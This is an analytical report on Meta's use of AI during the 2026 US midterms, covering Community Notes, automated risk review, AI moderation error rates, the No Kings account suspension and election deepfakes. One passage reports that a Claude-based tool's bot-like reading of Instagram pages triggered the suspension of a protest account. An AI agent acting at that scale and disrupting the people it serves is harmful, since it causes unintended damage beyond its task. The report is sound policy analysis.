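Even with more notes, X failed to flag most of the false midterm claims examined by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In October 2026 NewsGuard reported that 93.1% had gone unflagged, including some promoted by X's owner, Elon Musk (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)). NewsGuard and Indicator chose their posts differently, so the gap between the 6.9% flagged in NewsGuard's sample and Indicator's 20.5% may not be due to the subject matter. Still, under the model we would expect such a gap if election claims divide raters more than other falsehoods do.

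The most direct evidence on Meta's own platforms during the midterms is a review published the day after the vote, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Mantzarlis found that amateur fact-checkers behaved differently from professionals. Notes on politicians' posts covered speech that Meta's old fact-checking program had exempted. But if some of those notes were not fact checks, a count of all notes will overstate how much false information they corrected.

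### Speed and effect on sharing

Meta shared its average time to consensus with the Oversight Board only in confidence, so the public evidence on speed comes from X. Research that Laprevotte cites found that notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Another analysis, cited by the Board, put the average at 65.7 hours. With either delay, a false claim posted on the eve of an election would usually get its note after the polls had closed.

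Professional fact-checking was slow too. During the 2022 midterms, fact-checking organizations published articles a median of four days after a false narrative first appeared. The delay for a note is not directly comparable, because it is measured from a particular post, which may repeat a rumor that is already days old.

People on X share a post much less after a note appears on it. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts and another that found a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts. The second study also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

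These reductions apply only after a note appears, and earlier studies of X found that a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by then. If reposts follow the same pattern, cutting the remaining fifth by 46% to 62% would reduce a post's total reposts by only about 9% to 12%. This rough estimate shows how notes can have a large effect on a single post but a small effect on misinformation as a whole.

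The lawmakers were right that Meta does not limit the distribution of posts with notes, but evidence from X suggests that such posts still spread less because some readers choose not to share them after seeing the note.

Meta's notes may have a weaker effect because Meta shows a shortened banner, whereas X's original design put the note directly below the post, where readers could see it without clicking. Researchers would need Meta's data to find out how much this matters. Meta has said it plans to release data comparable to X's, including note text and ratings, but the Board did not yet have it in March 2026. This makes the first part of question 8, on the program's measured impact, much harder for outsiders to answer than the part on volume.

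### The Oversight Board's opinion

In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries, if any, it should leave out when it expanded Community Notes outside the United States. Meta asked the Board not to examine the product's general design or how its algorithm worked. The Board said in its opinion, published on March 26, 2026, that it had not evaluated how well the program worked in the United States. Because the Board had little data from Meta, it relied mainly on research about X, but it warned that Meta's platforms differ from X in size, users and how posts go viral.

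The opinion therefore does not judge the safeguard that the lawmakers criticized five months later, although some of the Board's reasoning applies to any election. The Board found that notes can help voters where the press is free and people can take part without fear. It feared that where those conditions are missing, the system might publish notes that mislead people about facts they need to vote. The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes before or during a major election if the company's tests show that its protections are insufficient.

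The Board was also concerned about delay. A false claim can influence voters before a note appears, and it can keep circulating while candidates dispute the result. The Board called notes used on their own "potentially an inadequate mitigation measure" for misleading content that Meta does not remove. It cited the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in England. Five prominent X accounts that had spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the unrest, and only one of the posts received a note.

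The Board wanted Meta to explain how notes would fit with its other election work, such as its Election Operations Center, before introducing them ahead of an election. Meta's plan for the US midterms lists both notes and the center but doesn't describe any connection between them. Since Meta doesn't move urgent posts up the contributors' feed, staff at the center who spot a viral falsehood apparently have no way to ask contributors to deal with it first.

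The Board acknowledged that the old fact-checking program had limits, citing an earlier finding that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. It wrote that notes could supply context in some countries where professional fact-checking is scarce. It preferred using both, since a platform that stops paying for fact-checkers' articles may leave its note contributors with fewer sources to cite.

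The Board recommended that the expansion initially leave out countries with repressive governments, a history of large disinformation networks, an ongoing crisis or persistent obstacles to internet access. X's model treats political divisions as a single line from one camp to another, and the Board urged extreme caution in places where they don't fit that pattern. There, two rival majority groups might agree on a note hostile to a minority, and the algorithm would count their shared prejudice as consensus.

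The Board formally recommended that every six months Meta send it the criteria for choosing countries, with evidence of how Meta had applied them. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing this "in part". It said it would keep the Board informed and consider when to delay a launch because of an election, but it did not commit to the six-month schedule or to a fixed rule about elections.

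### The test in Latin America

Meta's Latin American test began three months later and followed some of the Board's advice. The American program already supported six languages, including Spanish, which removed one obstacle the Board had identified.

Keeping the notes from the public during the trial also fits the Board's advice to test before launching, but the choice of countries is harder to reconcile with that advice. The International Fact-Checking Network pointed to well-documented disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and said that Nicaragua had abolished elections and was arbitrarily detaining dissidents.

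Hiding the notes prevents a bad one from misleading voters but does not remove the risk to the people who write and rate them. The Board had warned that a contributor's activity could reveal their political opinions to a government that punishes dissent. It asked Meta to demonstrate strong privacy protections, including tests that simulate an attack, before introducing notes in such countries. Meta had told the Board that it keeps contributors' records separate from their user profiles. The Board replied that it needed a more detailed account of the system to judge whether this would protect contributors.

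## AI in the review of new Meta features

Fact-checking and Community Notes deal with posts already online, while risk review takes place before a change launches. The automation of risk review was the lawmakers' main complaint about Meta's own use of AI. Their evidence was NPR's report from May 2025, which was more than a year old by then, and they cited nothing about how the process had developed since.

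### Review by people

In the older procedure, a team of privacy experts from different departments examined each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they disagreed with the product team about the risks, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to Zuckerberg. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, which describes the process as of 2024, reports that an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices were reviewed each month.

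Other specialists considered whether an update could harm minors or help misinformation spread. Meta calls work on misinformation "integrity", which also covers violent content. Product teams needed the reviewers' approval to launch, so a skeptical reviewer could delay a change or at least force a discussion about it.

People did nearly all of this work, but by 2024 Meta was already using software to speed up privacy reviews by reusing its decisions on similar projects.

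### What NPR reported

Meta told employees about a much larger change in March 2025 and introduced it gradually from April and May, according to heise online's *Internal documents*, which summarizes NPR's reporting. A product team now fills out a questionnaire about its project. An AI system then returns what one internal slide called an "instant decision", which lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch.

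A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it raises a new kind of risk or when the product team asks for a human review (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, 2025). Somebody, or the software, must first recognize that a risk is new, and a team that asks for a human review is volunteering for a slower process that might rule against it.

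In February 2025, The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might no longer have the authority to delay a launch, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

Users in the European Union may be less affected. Internal messages indicated that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of product decisions for the EU, partly because of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The lawmakers objected to a similar regional difference in fact-checking but did not mention this one.

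### The 90% figure

Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* describes Meta as "aiming" for AI to carry out up to 90% of its privacy and integrity risk assessments. The target is a share of reviews, so a new button and a redesigned feed could each count as one. Congressman Kevin Mullin and his colleagues wrote that up to 90% "could now be automated", which fairly describes a plan but could leave readers thinking Meta had already reached that level. Meta has not published the share it actually automated.

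Meta conducted 1,400 privacy reviews a month in 2024, so automating 90% of them would have left about 140 for people. Because many software updates are trivial, that might be enough if those 140 were the ones that needed human review.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts for "novel or complex issues". When *Fortune* asked about the details of NPR's report, Meta neither confirmed nor denied them (Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*). The documents showed that Meta was also considering AI review for sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods.

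These accounts may be compatible, since Meta could consider misinformation serious and still classify a particular change as unlikely to affect it. But if Meta automates only low-risk decisions and reaches its target, it must classify up to nine in ten changes as low-risk. Meta has not published its criteria, so it is unclear whether that share is reasonable or whether a person would review an ordinary adjustment to Facebook's feed ranking.

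### The objections

A former Meta executive told NPR that if the new process meant more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition", Meta was "creating higher risks". Under the old procedure, reviewers could provide that opposition by arguing with a product team and taking the argument to senior managers. An AI system can list a risk, but it has no standing in the company to press the point. The lawmakers had the same concern.

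Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's new products regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, thought some automation could improve the process, but that the quality of reviews would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, was more favorable. She said a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time, but that people need to check the systems.

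The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington, argued on more technical grounds that AI reproduces patterns from its training and so cannot identify new risks, though identifying them is a main purpose of risk assessment (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*). This claim is too strong, because a language model can suggest plausible ways to abuse a feature it has never encountered. Models have also improved considerably since the article appeared.

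Their other argument is stronger. If Meta trains a system on its past reviews, they wrote, the system will learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve, including products that turned out to be harmful. Meta hasn't said it trains a model this way, but it does say it reuses earlier decisions. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because it could apply a lax standard very accurately.

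The critics were comparing AI with a human process that also had failures. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji themselves describe an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. In 2023, two years before the change NPR reported, the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency) said that an independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program. To judge whether automation has made risk review worse, one would need to know how often people and the AI system each miss a serious risk, and Meta has published neither rate.

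### Staff cuts and the system in 2026

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization in October 2025, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, who oversees product compliance and privacy, told employees that Meta was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process, and that this had made its compliance work more accurate. He did not say how many roles he was cutting. The cuts also affected program managers for product risk, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

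The Week also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Both explanations could be true, since a company can automate a process because the software works well and because it wants fewer delays.

Meta made more layoffs across the company in May 2026, when it had about 78,000 employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Protti's account of the new system, published two months earlier, does not include the number of reviewers who remained.

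By then Meta had organized risk review around hundreds of reusable requirements. A later edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, covering 2025, cites a rule that Meta must delete a user's data within a certain period after a request. Product teams apply the requirements as they build, and automated checks test whether the product still complies. If no requirement covers a new product, senior experts decide what to do, and Meta turns their decision into a requirement for later projects.

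Written requirements work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether Meta deletes data on time. It is harder to write a requirement that determines whether a ranking change will help false stories about a candidate spread, because that depends on what people are posting and how they will react.

The same edition reports 1,800 reviews a month, almost 30% more than in 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, because the scope had widened from privacy review to all risk review. Meta may still have been handling more reviews with fewer reviewers.

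In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that the system fills in documents, finds relevant requirements and scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins. He said it was producing "dramatically better outcomes", but he gave no error rates or examples of risks it had caught, and did not mention elections.

Protti's description of the reviewers' role is also ambiguous. He wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". If an expert checks every result before launch, the AI is only assisting and the lawmakers' fear is largely misplaced. But Protti also wrote that Meta wanted manual work to be "the fallback", and under the October 2025 arrangement, AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later. This would let an update reach users before any person had looked at it.

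### How a missed risk could reach voters

Suppose that in September of an election year, a team wants Facebook's feed to favor posts that people often send to their friends. The team reports on the questionnaire that the change uses data Meta already has and isn't aimed at minors. The system finds no violations and approves the change at once. A reviewer who had worked on earlier elections might have asked whether the feed would also favor false stories that people send to their friends in October, such as an invented scandal about a candidate.

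After the launch, Facebook shows the invented scandal to more people. In the US, fact-checkers' ratings would no longer reduce the post's reach. If auditors discover the mistake in December, Meta can fix the feed, but the election will be over. A later audit therefore protects voters less well than it protects users from a problem like a confusing privacy setting.

A change to sharing could also let a rumor spread further before anyone corrected it, for example if WhatsApp let people forward a message to many more chats at once. This would be harder for Meta to notice because personal messages on WhatsApp are encrypted and Meta cannot read them.

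Meta has other chances to catch such an error. Its Election Operations Center might notice the scandal spreading, and engineers could reverse the change, but they would first have to connect the viral post to the change that had helped it. Meta reviews 1,800 launches and changes a month, or around 60 a day, so the connection might not be obvious unless the team had first tested the new ranking on a small group of users.

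Neither the lawmakers nor the current and former employees in NPR's report identified any election that an automated risk review had harmed. Mullin's office criticized the likeness tool that Meta withdrew in July 2026, but did not say whether software or people had approved it.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the system is safe. Meta does not publish its assessments, so an outsider who noticed a harmful change to the feed could not know who or what had approved it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want regulators to require risk assessments and want companies to publish them, which would make it possible to trace such a case.

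### Meta's duty under its FTC settlement

In 2019 the US government accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of violating a 2012 privacy order. The company paid a record $5 billion penalty and accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares users' information, and to record the decision and any safeguards.

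If a change presents a material risk to that information, Meta must write a fuller report that describes the risks and lists any known safeguards it chose not to use, with its reasons. A compliance officer sends the reports every quarter to Zuckerberg and to an independent assessor. The assessor evaluates the whole program every two years for 20 years, and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

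The order's provisions on privacy review do not require a person to carry it out. By contrast, Meta's monitoring of outside app developers must include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans". The order also requires Meta to adjust its program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Automation therefore seems to be allowed, as long as the reviews still assess the risks properly and a named employee remains responsible for the program.

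The order would do little for elections even if it required human reviewers. It covers risks to the "privacy, confidentiality, and Integrity" of users' information, but "Integrity" there means protection from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification, and doesn't cover misinformation. Meta could review the feed change in the example above, correctly conclude that it posed no risk to users' data, and comply with the order without considering the election.

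## AI in the removal of posts and accounts

Content enforcement, unlike risk review, deals with posts, ads and accounts already on Meta's platforms. The lawmakers thought Meta was doing too little enforcement. In the last weeks of the campaign, Meta faced a complaint that it was doing too much, after its software suspended a protest movement's Instagram account during an early-voting drive.

### How Meta catches a post

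Suppose someone comments on a congresswoman's Facebook page that she ought to be shot. A classifier, a program trained on examples to recognize violations, scores how likely the comment is to break the rule against threats. Classifiers sort posts into those to leave up, take down or send to a person, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

The sorting depends on confidence thresholds. A hypothetical system might remove a comment automatically if its score is above 95%, send it to a reviewer if the score is between 70% and 95%, and otherwise leave it up. Raising the thresholds means fewer comments come down.

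This search is called proactive enforcement because it happens before anybody complains. Another user can still report the comment if the classifier misses it, and the person who wrote it can appeal if Meta removes it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that users can still report content and appeal removals as Meta brings in more AI.

Meta also runs security systems that monitor how an account behaves rather than what it posts. An account that loads pages far faster than a person could read them may belong to a bot, and the software can suspend it.

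### Two kinds of error

Meta can remove a post that broke no rule, which is a false positive, or leave up a post that did, which is a false negative. Two measures describe how often each happens:

precision = correct removals ÷ all removals

recall = correct removals ÷ all violations

Suppose users write 100,000 comments on candidates' pages and 1,000 of them are real threats. The table shows what might happen if Meta raised its threshold.

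| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Threats among them | 800 | 450 |
| Harmless comments removed | 200 | 50 |
| Threats left up | 200 | 550 |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 45% |

With the higher threshold, Meta wrongly removes 150 fewer comments but leaves up 350 more threats. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave up a threat than to delete a harmless comment. A better classifier could reduce both errors, but changing the threshold on the same classifier usually reduces one and increases the other.

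### The relaxed filters of 2025

Meta made this kind of trade-off in January 2025, when it also announced the end of US fact-checking. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan's statement in the announcement that Meta had been "over-enforcing our rules, limiting legitimate political debate". Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

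Meta would keep scanning for illegal material and severe violations. For lesser violations, it would generally wait for a user's report, and it would require more confidence before taking a post down. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for deleting fewer innocent people's posts.

Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* (2026) lists three areas where Meta scaled back its proactive enforcement: violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. All three matter to candidates and election workers, who are frequent targets of abuse.

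The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter moderation, warned early on in *More Transparency and Less Spin* that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Automatic removals instead fell by about half, from 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to figures from Meta's transparency reports cited in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, far too little to make up for the drop in automatic removals.

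Kaplan's estimate suggests that fewer mistaken removals can't fully explain the drop. If two in ten of the 35 million removals had been mistakes, eliminating those mistakes would have reduced the total by 7 million, but it fell by nearly 18 million. The rest of the drop would have to come from violations that Meta no longer caught or from users posting fewer violations. However, the estimate covered all of Meta's removals, and mistakes may have been more common in areas such as hateful conduct, where a post's meaning often depends on context.

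### Meta's error figures

Later in 2025, Meta began publishing its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today, so up to 13 of every 100 removals on Instagram may still have been wrong. Kaplan's estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of 80% to 90%. The newer figures are consistent with some improvement, though the Instagram figure could fall within the old range.

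Meta also reports its errors as a share of all content, which makes them look much smaller. It says it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced that quarter. Even a percentage that small can affect a great many people, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The true number of mistakes could be much lower, because Meta gives only an upper limit.

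The rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled false positives "during a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The same bug in the last week before an election could have silenced many campaigns while barely changing the quarterly average.

Precision is calculated only from the posts Meta removed, so it does not measure what Meta missed. If Meta had removed only one post all quarter, an obvious threat, its precision would have been 100%. Social Media Today similarly objected that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. It also noted that proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell 20% over three quarters.

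Meta's best measure that accounts for posts its filters missed is prevalence, an estimate of how often people see violating content. Meta makes the estimate by having reviewers label a sample of content. It reported that prevalence stayed steady in most areas at the end of 2025, and that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.2% to about 0.15%.

This is evidence against the idea that the relaxed filters caused a large increase in harmful posts, but it has weaknesses. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter, and Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Changes in how reviewers label posts could also hide a real increase. Meta has also said that it will start using AI to help measure prevalence. If it uses similar models to find violations and to estimate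 how many it missed, both could overlook the same posts.

These figures are relevant to question 9 of the lawmakers' letter, which asked how much content Meta had taken down. Meta publishes removal totals in its enforcement reports, so the members could have worked out part of the answer. They could not have found Meta's recall, or its precision for political posts alone. An average that includes spam and nudity may be a poor guide to how accurately Meta removes posts from a heated argument over a ballot measure.

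Meta also publishes its figures after a delay. It now reports twice a year, and it published its data for the second half of 2025 in March 2026. On the same schedule, its data for the months around the midterms would appear in about March 2027.

### Threats against members of Congress

On June 9, 2026, CCDH published *Safety Off*, a study of what happened to lawmakers after Meta relaxed its filters. It includes a before-and-after comparison, which the lawmakers' example of extremist clips on Instagram lacked.

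The researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House, 50 from each party, over the six months before the change and the six months after. They used two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to find the abusive comments, and checked the results by hand. Their main finding was that abusive comments had tripled and violent threats had quadrupled.

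The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the last column of the table compares each type's share of all comments before and after the change.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | more than 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
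| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | No change |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |

A lawmaker who receives four times as many threats is worse off, whatever else is in the comments, but the raw counts overstate the filters' effect because total comments also grew. Bullying grew at exactly the same rate as the total. Threats and hateful comments became about 70% more common as a share of all comments, a serious increase but much smaller than the increase in raw counts.

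Even that increase may not be entirely due to the filters. Meta had also stopped limiting political content in people's feeds and begun recommending more of it, so more users were seeing posts by politicians they did not follow. Some of these users were probably more hostile than a member's usual audience. The six months after the change also covered the start of Trump's second term. A similar count on a platform that had not changed its rules would help to separate these causes.

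The reported accuracy of about 79% also adds uncertainty. It probably describes a sample that included many of the comments the models had flagged. It cannot apply to all the comments, because a 21% error rate would then mean more than 1.6 million errors in a study that found about 102,000 abusive comments. If the models made similar errors in both periods, the counts would be inaccurate, but the comparison between the periods would mostly hold.

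A separate study by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, similarly found that antisemitic comments to the 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from an average of 6.5 a day to 29.9 after early February 2025. JNS, a Jewish news agency, called this a 500% increase, but those figures give an increase of 360%.

Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", in a statement carried by The Star's *Watchdog*. This does not contradict the study, because prevalence covers everything people see on the platform, and comments to 100 politicians are too small a part of that to affect it. The statement was also about hateful conduct, while the study's most alarming finding was about threats of violence, which fall under a different rule.

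Meta said it could not address the report's claims because it had not received the report in advance, although the news agency AFP had shared it with the company. WIRED had also sent Meta examples of the comments, according to Ynetnews, and many of them reportedly disappeared from Facebook shortly before the study came out. If Meta removed them for breaking its rules, its systems had left up violations that its staff could recognize once someone pointed them out.

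John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, told CCDH that a rise in such harms "should not be any surprise" when companies reduce oversight. Concern about the relaxed filters therefore extended beyond the Democrats who signed the August letter.

### Language models in place of reviewers

The second change is that the new tools Meta announced in March 2026 are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Older classifiers learn to spot patterns for a particular type of violation, while a language model can take in a written rule and the surrounding conversation, which should help it tell a threat from a joke about one.

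Meta reported these results from early tests:

- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

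None of these tests concerned political content. The impersonation result comes closest, since a system that catches a fake celebrity might also catch a fake candidate. But whether an account belongs to a singer has a definite answer, while people disagree about whether "string him up" under a senator's post is a threat or a figure of speech, because that depends on the context.

Meta said it would compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, switch to the system only once it had consistently done better than current methods, and keep checking its accuracy after deployment. Meta has not published the results by subject, so outsiders cannot tell whether a system met that standard for political speech or only on average across all subjects.

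The June 2026 reports that language models had already replaced people for about half of review requests all come from one *Financial Times* article. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) both summarize that article, so they do not confirm it independently. The Decoder dates this change to 2025, but Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy its more advanced systems.

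The year-end goal of 90% or more is separate from the 90% figure for risk review and covers only some types of content. Neither summary lists these types, so it's unclear whether they include political posts.

Meta told the newspaper that its language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. This advantage is much smaller than in the March test on sexual solicitation, and is probably a better guide to how the models would perform on posts in general.

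One employee said that the models still removed harmless posts or made them hard to find, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that Meta did not measure performance sufficiently, which it denied. The newspaper's sources said the change would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its spending on AI. Meta disputed that this was the reason for the change.

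The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. This should make them consistent with Meta's earlier practice, but they may also have learned its mistakes. Staff have since been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark, Meta's own model, so the rollout involved changing models as well as moving work from people to software.

Contractors were the first to lose work. In Dublin, 720 jobs were at risk at one company that moderates content and trains AI, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). The cuts make the shift to AI moderation harder to reverse, because Meta could not quickly replace experienced reviewers if the models did badly during an election.

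### The No Kings suspension

The No Kings Coalition organizes protests against President Trump. On October 17, 2026, it held a national day of action to encourage early voting, with nearly 3,000 events by its own count. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The page disappeared from public view, and the people who ran it could not log in.

According to an open letter to Zuckerberg from the No Kings Coalition (2026), the page returned at 3:03 p.m., and Meta admitted in an email that it had wrongly taken the account offline. The organizers did not regain access until 5:41 p.m., though Bloomberg, also citing the coalition, gave the time as 5:33. Either way, they could not post for about four hours at the height of the event.

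Meta gave two explanations. Shortly after 6 p.m. that day, its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems, as No Kings had. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, according to Judd Legum's newsletter (*Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, 2026).

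On Sunday Stone gave a different explanation, saying engineers had found that reading, not posting, triggered the suspension. A tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot activity. About an hour later, an automated review found the suspension was a mistake and restored the account, but the organizers took longer to regain control of it. Stone apologized again.

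He did not say which tool it was, who was operating it or what it was doing, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). The explanation would be plausible if somebody working for the coalition had connected an AI assistant to the account, perhaps to follow supporters' posts. The coalition could help settle this, but it did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

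If Stone's second explanation is right, a security system suspended No Kings because of how the account behaved, and the language models that are replacing reviewers did not make the decision. In that case, the looser filters of 2025 would not have prevented the suspension. More campaigns may have the same problem as they hand routine work to AI assistants, which can read far faster than a person.

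The case also shows a gap in Meta's promise that people would decide appeals over disabled accounts. The promise does not require a person to review an account before Meta suspends it. According to Meta, software both suspended the No Kings account and decided to restore it.

Meta has extra protections against mistakes involving prominent accounts. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board said the No Kings suspension "should have been caught by Meta's mistake-prevention systems" (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). The coalition asked Meta to guarantee human review within one hour of any automated action on midterm content. Such a review would not have prevented the suspension but might have shortened it.

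### Other accounts and the question of motive

Ten days later, on the evening of October 27, Meta suspended Latinos Con Angie, an Instagram page belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida. Her staff were posting at the time from a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican population. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had signed the August letter, spoke at the rally.

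Instagram's notice said that the account or its activity broke the rules on "account integrity" but gave no details. The page returned after about an hour, and Meta had not publicly explained the suspension by October 29, according to *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026). The notice gave Nixon until April 25, 2027 to appeal, but the election was a week away.

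Legum listed other cases that had affected Trump's critics. In September, Instagram disabled the accounts of Albanians protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Meta said disabling them was a mistake. In October, a Brazilian court ordered Meta to stop restricting the accounts of President Lula, who was running against a candidate Trump favored. Meta blamed the restrictions on technical glitches. Legum also noted that Meta had donated to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom and, at the Justice Department's request, had taken down a Facebook page about immigration raids in Chicago.

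In the Chicago case, Meta acted on a request from the administration, but there is no evidence of such a request about No Kings. Legum asked Meta whether it had heard from the administration or its allies about the group, and the company did not answer that question. Five Democratic senators and 14 state attorneys general also sought explanations. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026) reported that nobody had shown that Meta deliberately targeted the coalition.

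The suspicious-looking timing is also consistent with an automated mistake. Campaigns and their supporters are most active during a rally or a national protest, so a system that flags unusual activity is most likely to make mistakes then. Mistakes also do the most damage at those times.

Conservatives have had similar experiences. In January 2024, Instagram disabled the account of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, at 8:49 a.m. and rejected an appeal within six minutes of receiving it, according to The Daily Signal. The Federalist (2024) reported that Meta restored the account that afternoon, after conservatives protested, and blamed a bug. The institute's supporters also accused Meta of interfering in an election.

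That case shows that Meta's systems have also wrongly suspended accounts on the right. But it happened before Trump returned to office, so it cannot rule out a political motive in 2026. A list of errors against one side also cannot establish a motive without a count of errors against the other side. Meta could provide that count and release the enforcement logs for October 17, which the coalition requested in its letter.

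In June 2026, four months before No Kings, the Oversight Board raised broader concerns about suspensions in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It agreed that Meta had been right to ban a user who threatened a journalist with severe violence, but it questioned whether Meta's response to such threats was effective and whether Meta followed due process when disabling accounts. After the October suspension, the Board's co-chairs said Meta had the same two failures in elections, removing political speech that it should protect and leaving up material that undermines the vote.

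## Deepfakes and invented people in the 2026 campaign

The people behind the lawmakers' examples of AI-generated content had different aims. Republicans in the Texas and Georgia Senate races wanted to make an opponent look bad, the creator of the influencer Emily Hart wanted money, and whoever made the fake Irish news bulletin told people there would be no election. The table also includes a series of Texas ads the letter left out.

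| Case | Who made it | AI disclosure | Where it ran | Reported audience | Platform's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Catherine Connolly withdrawing, October 2025 | Unknown | Only "AI" in the account's name | Facebook, X | Almost 30,000 Facebook views | Facebook removed it after almost 12 hours; X labeled it |
| Senator Jon Ossoff on the shutdown, November 2025 | Mike Collins's Senate campaign | Small text, hard to find on a phone | X | No figure | None reported |
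| Emily Hart, banned February 2026 | A medical student in India | None for months | Instagram, Facebook | Millions of views, by the creator's account | Instagram banned the account; Facebook removed a page later |
| James Talarico reading his posts, March 2026 | Republicans' Senate campaign committee | Small, mostly faint text | X | No figure | None reported |
| Six parodies of Talarico, June 2026 | Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit | Not reported | Facebook, X | About 1.4 million Facebook impressions | None reported |

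### Attack ads in Texas and Georgia

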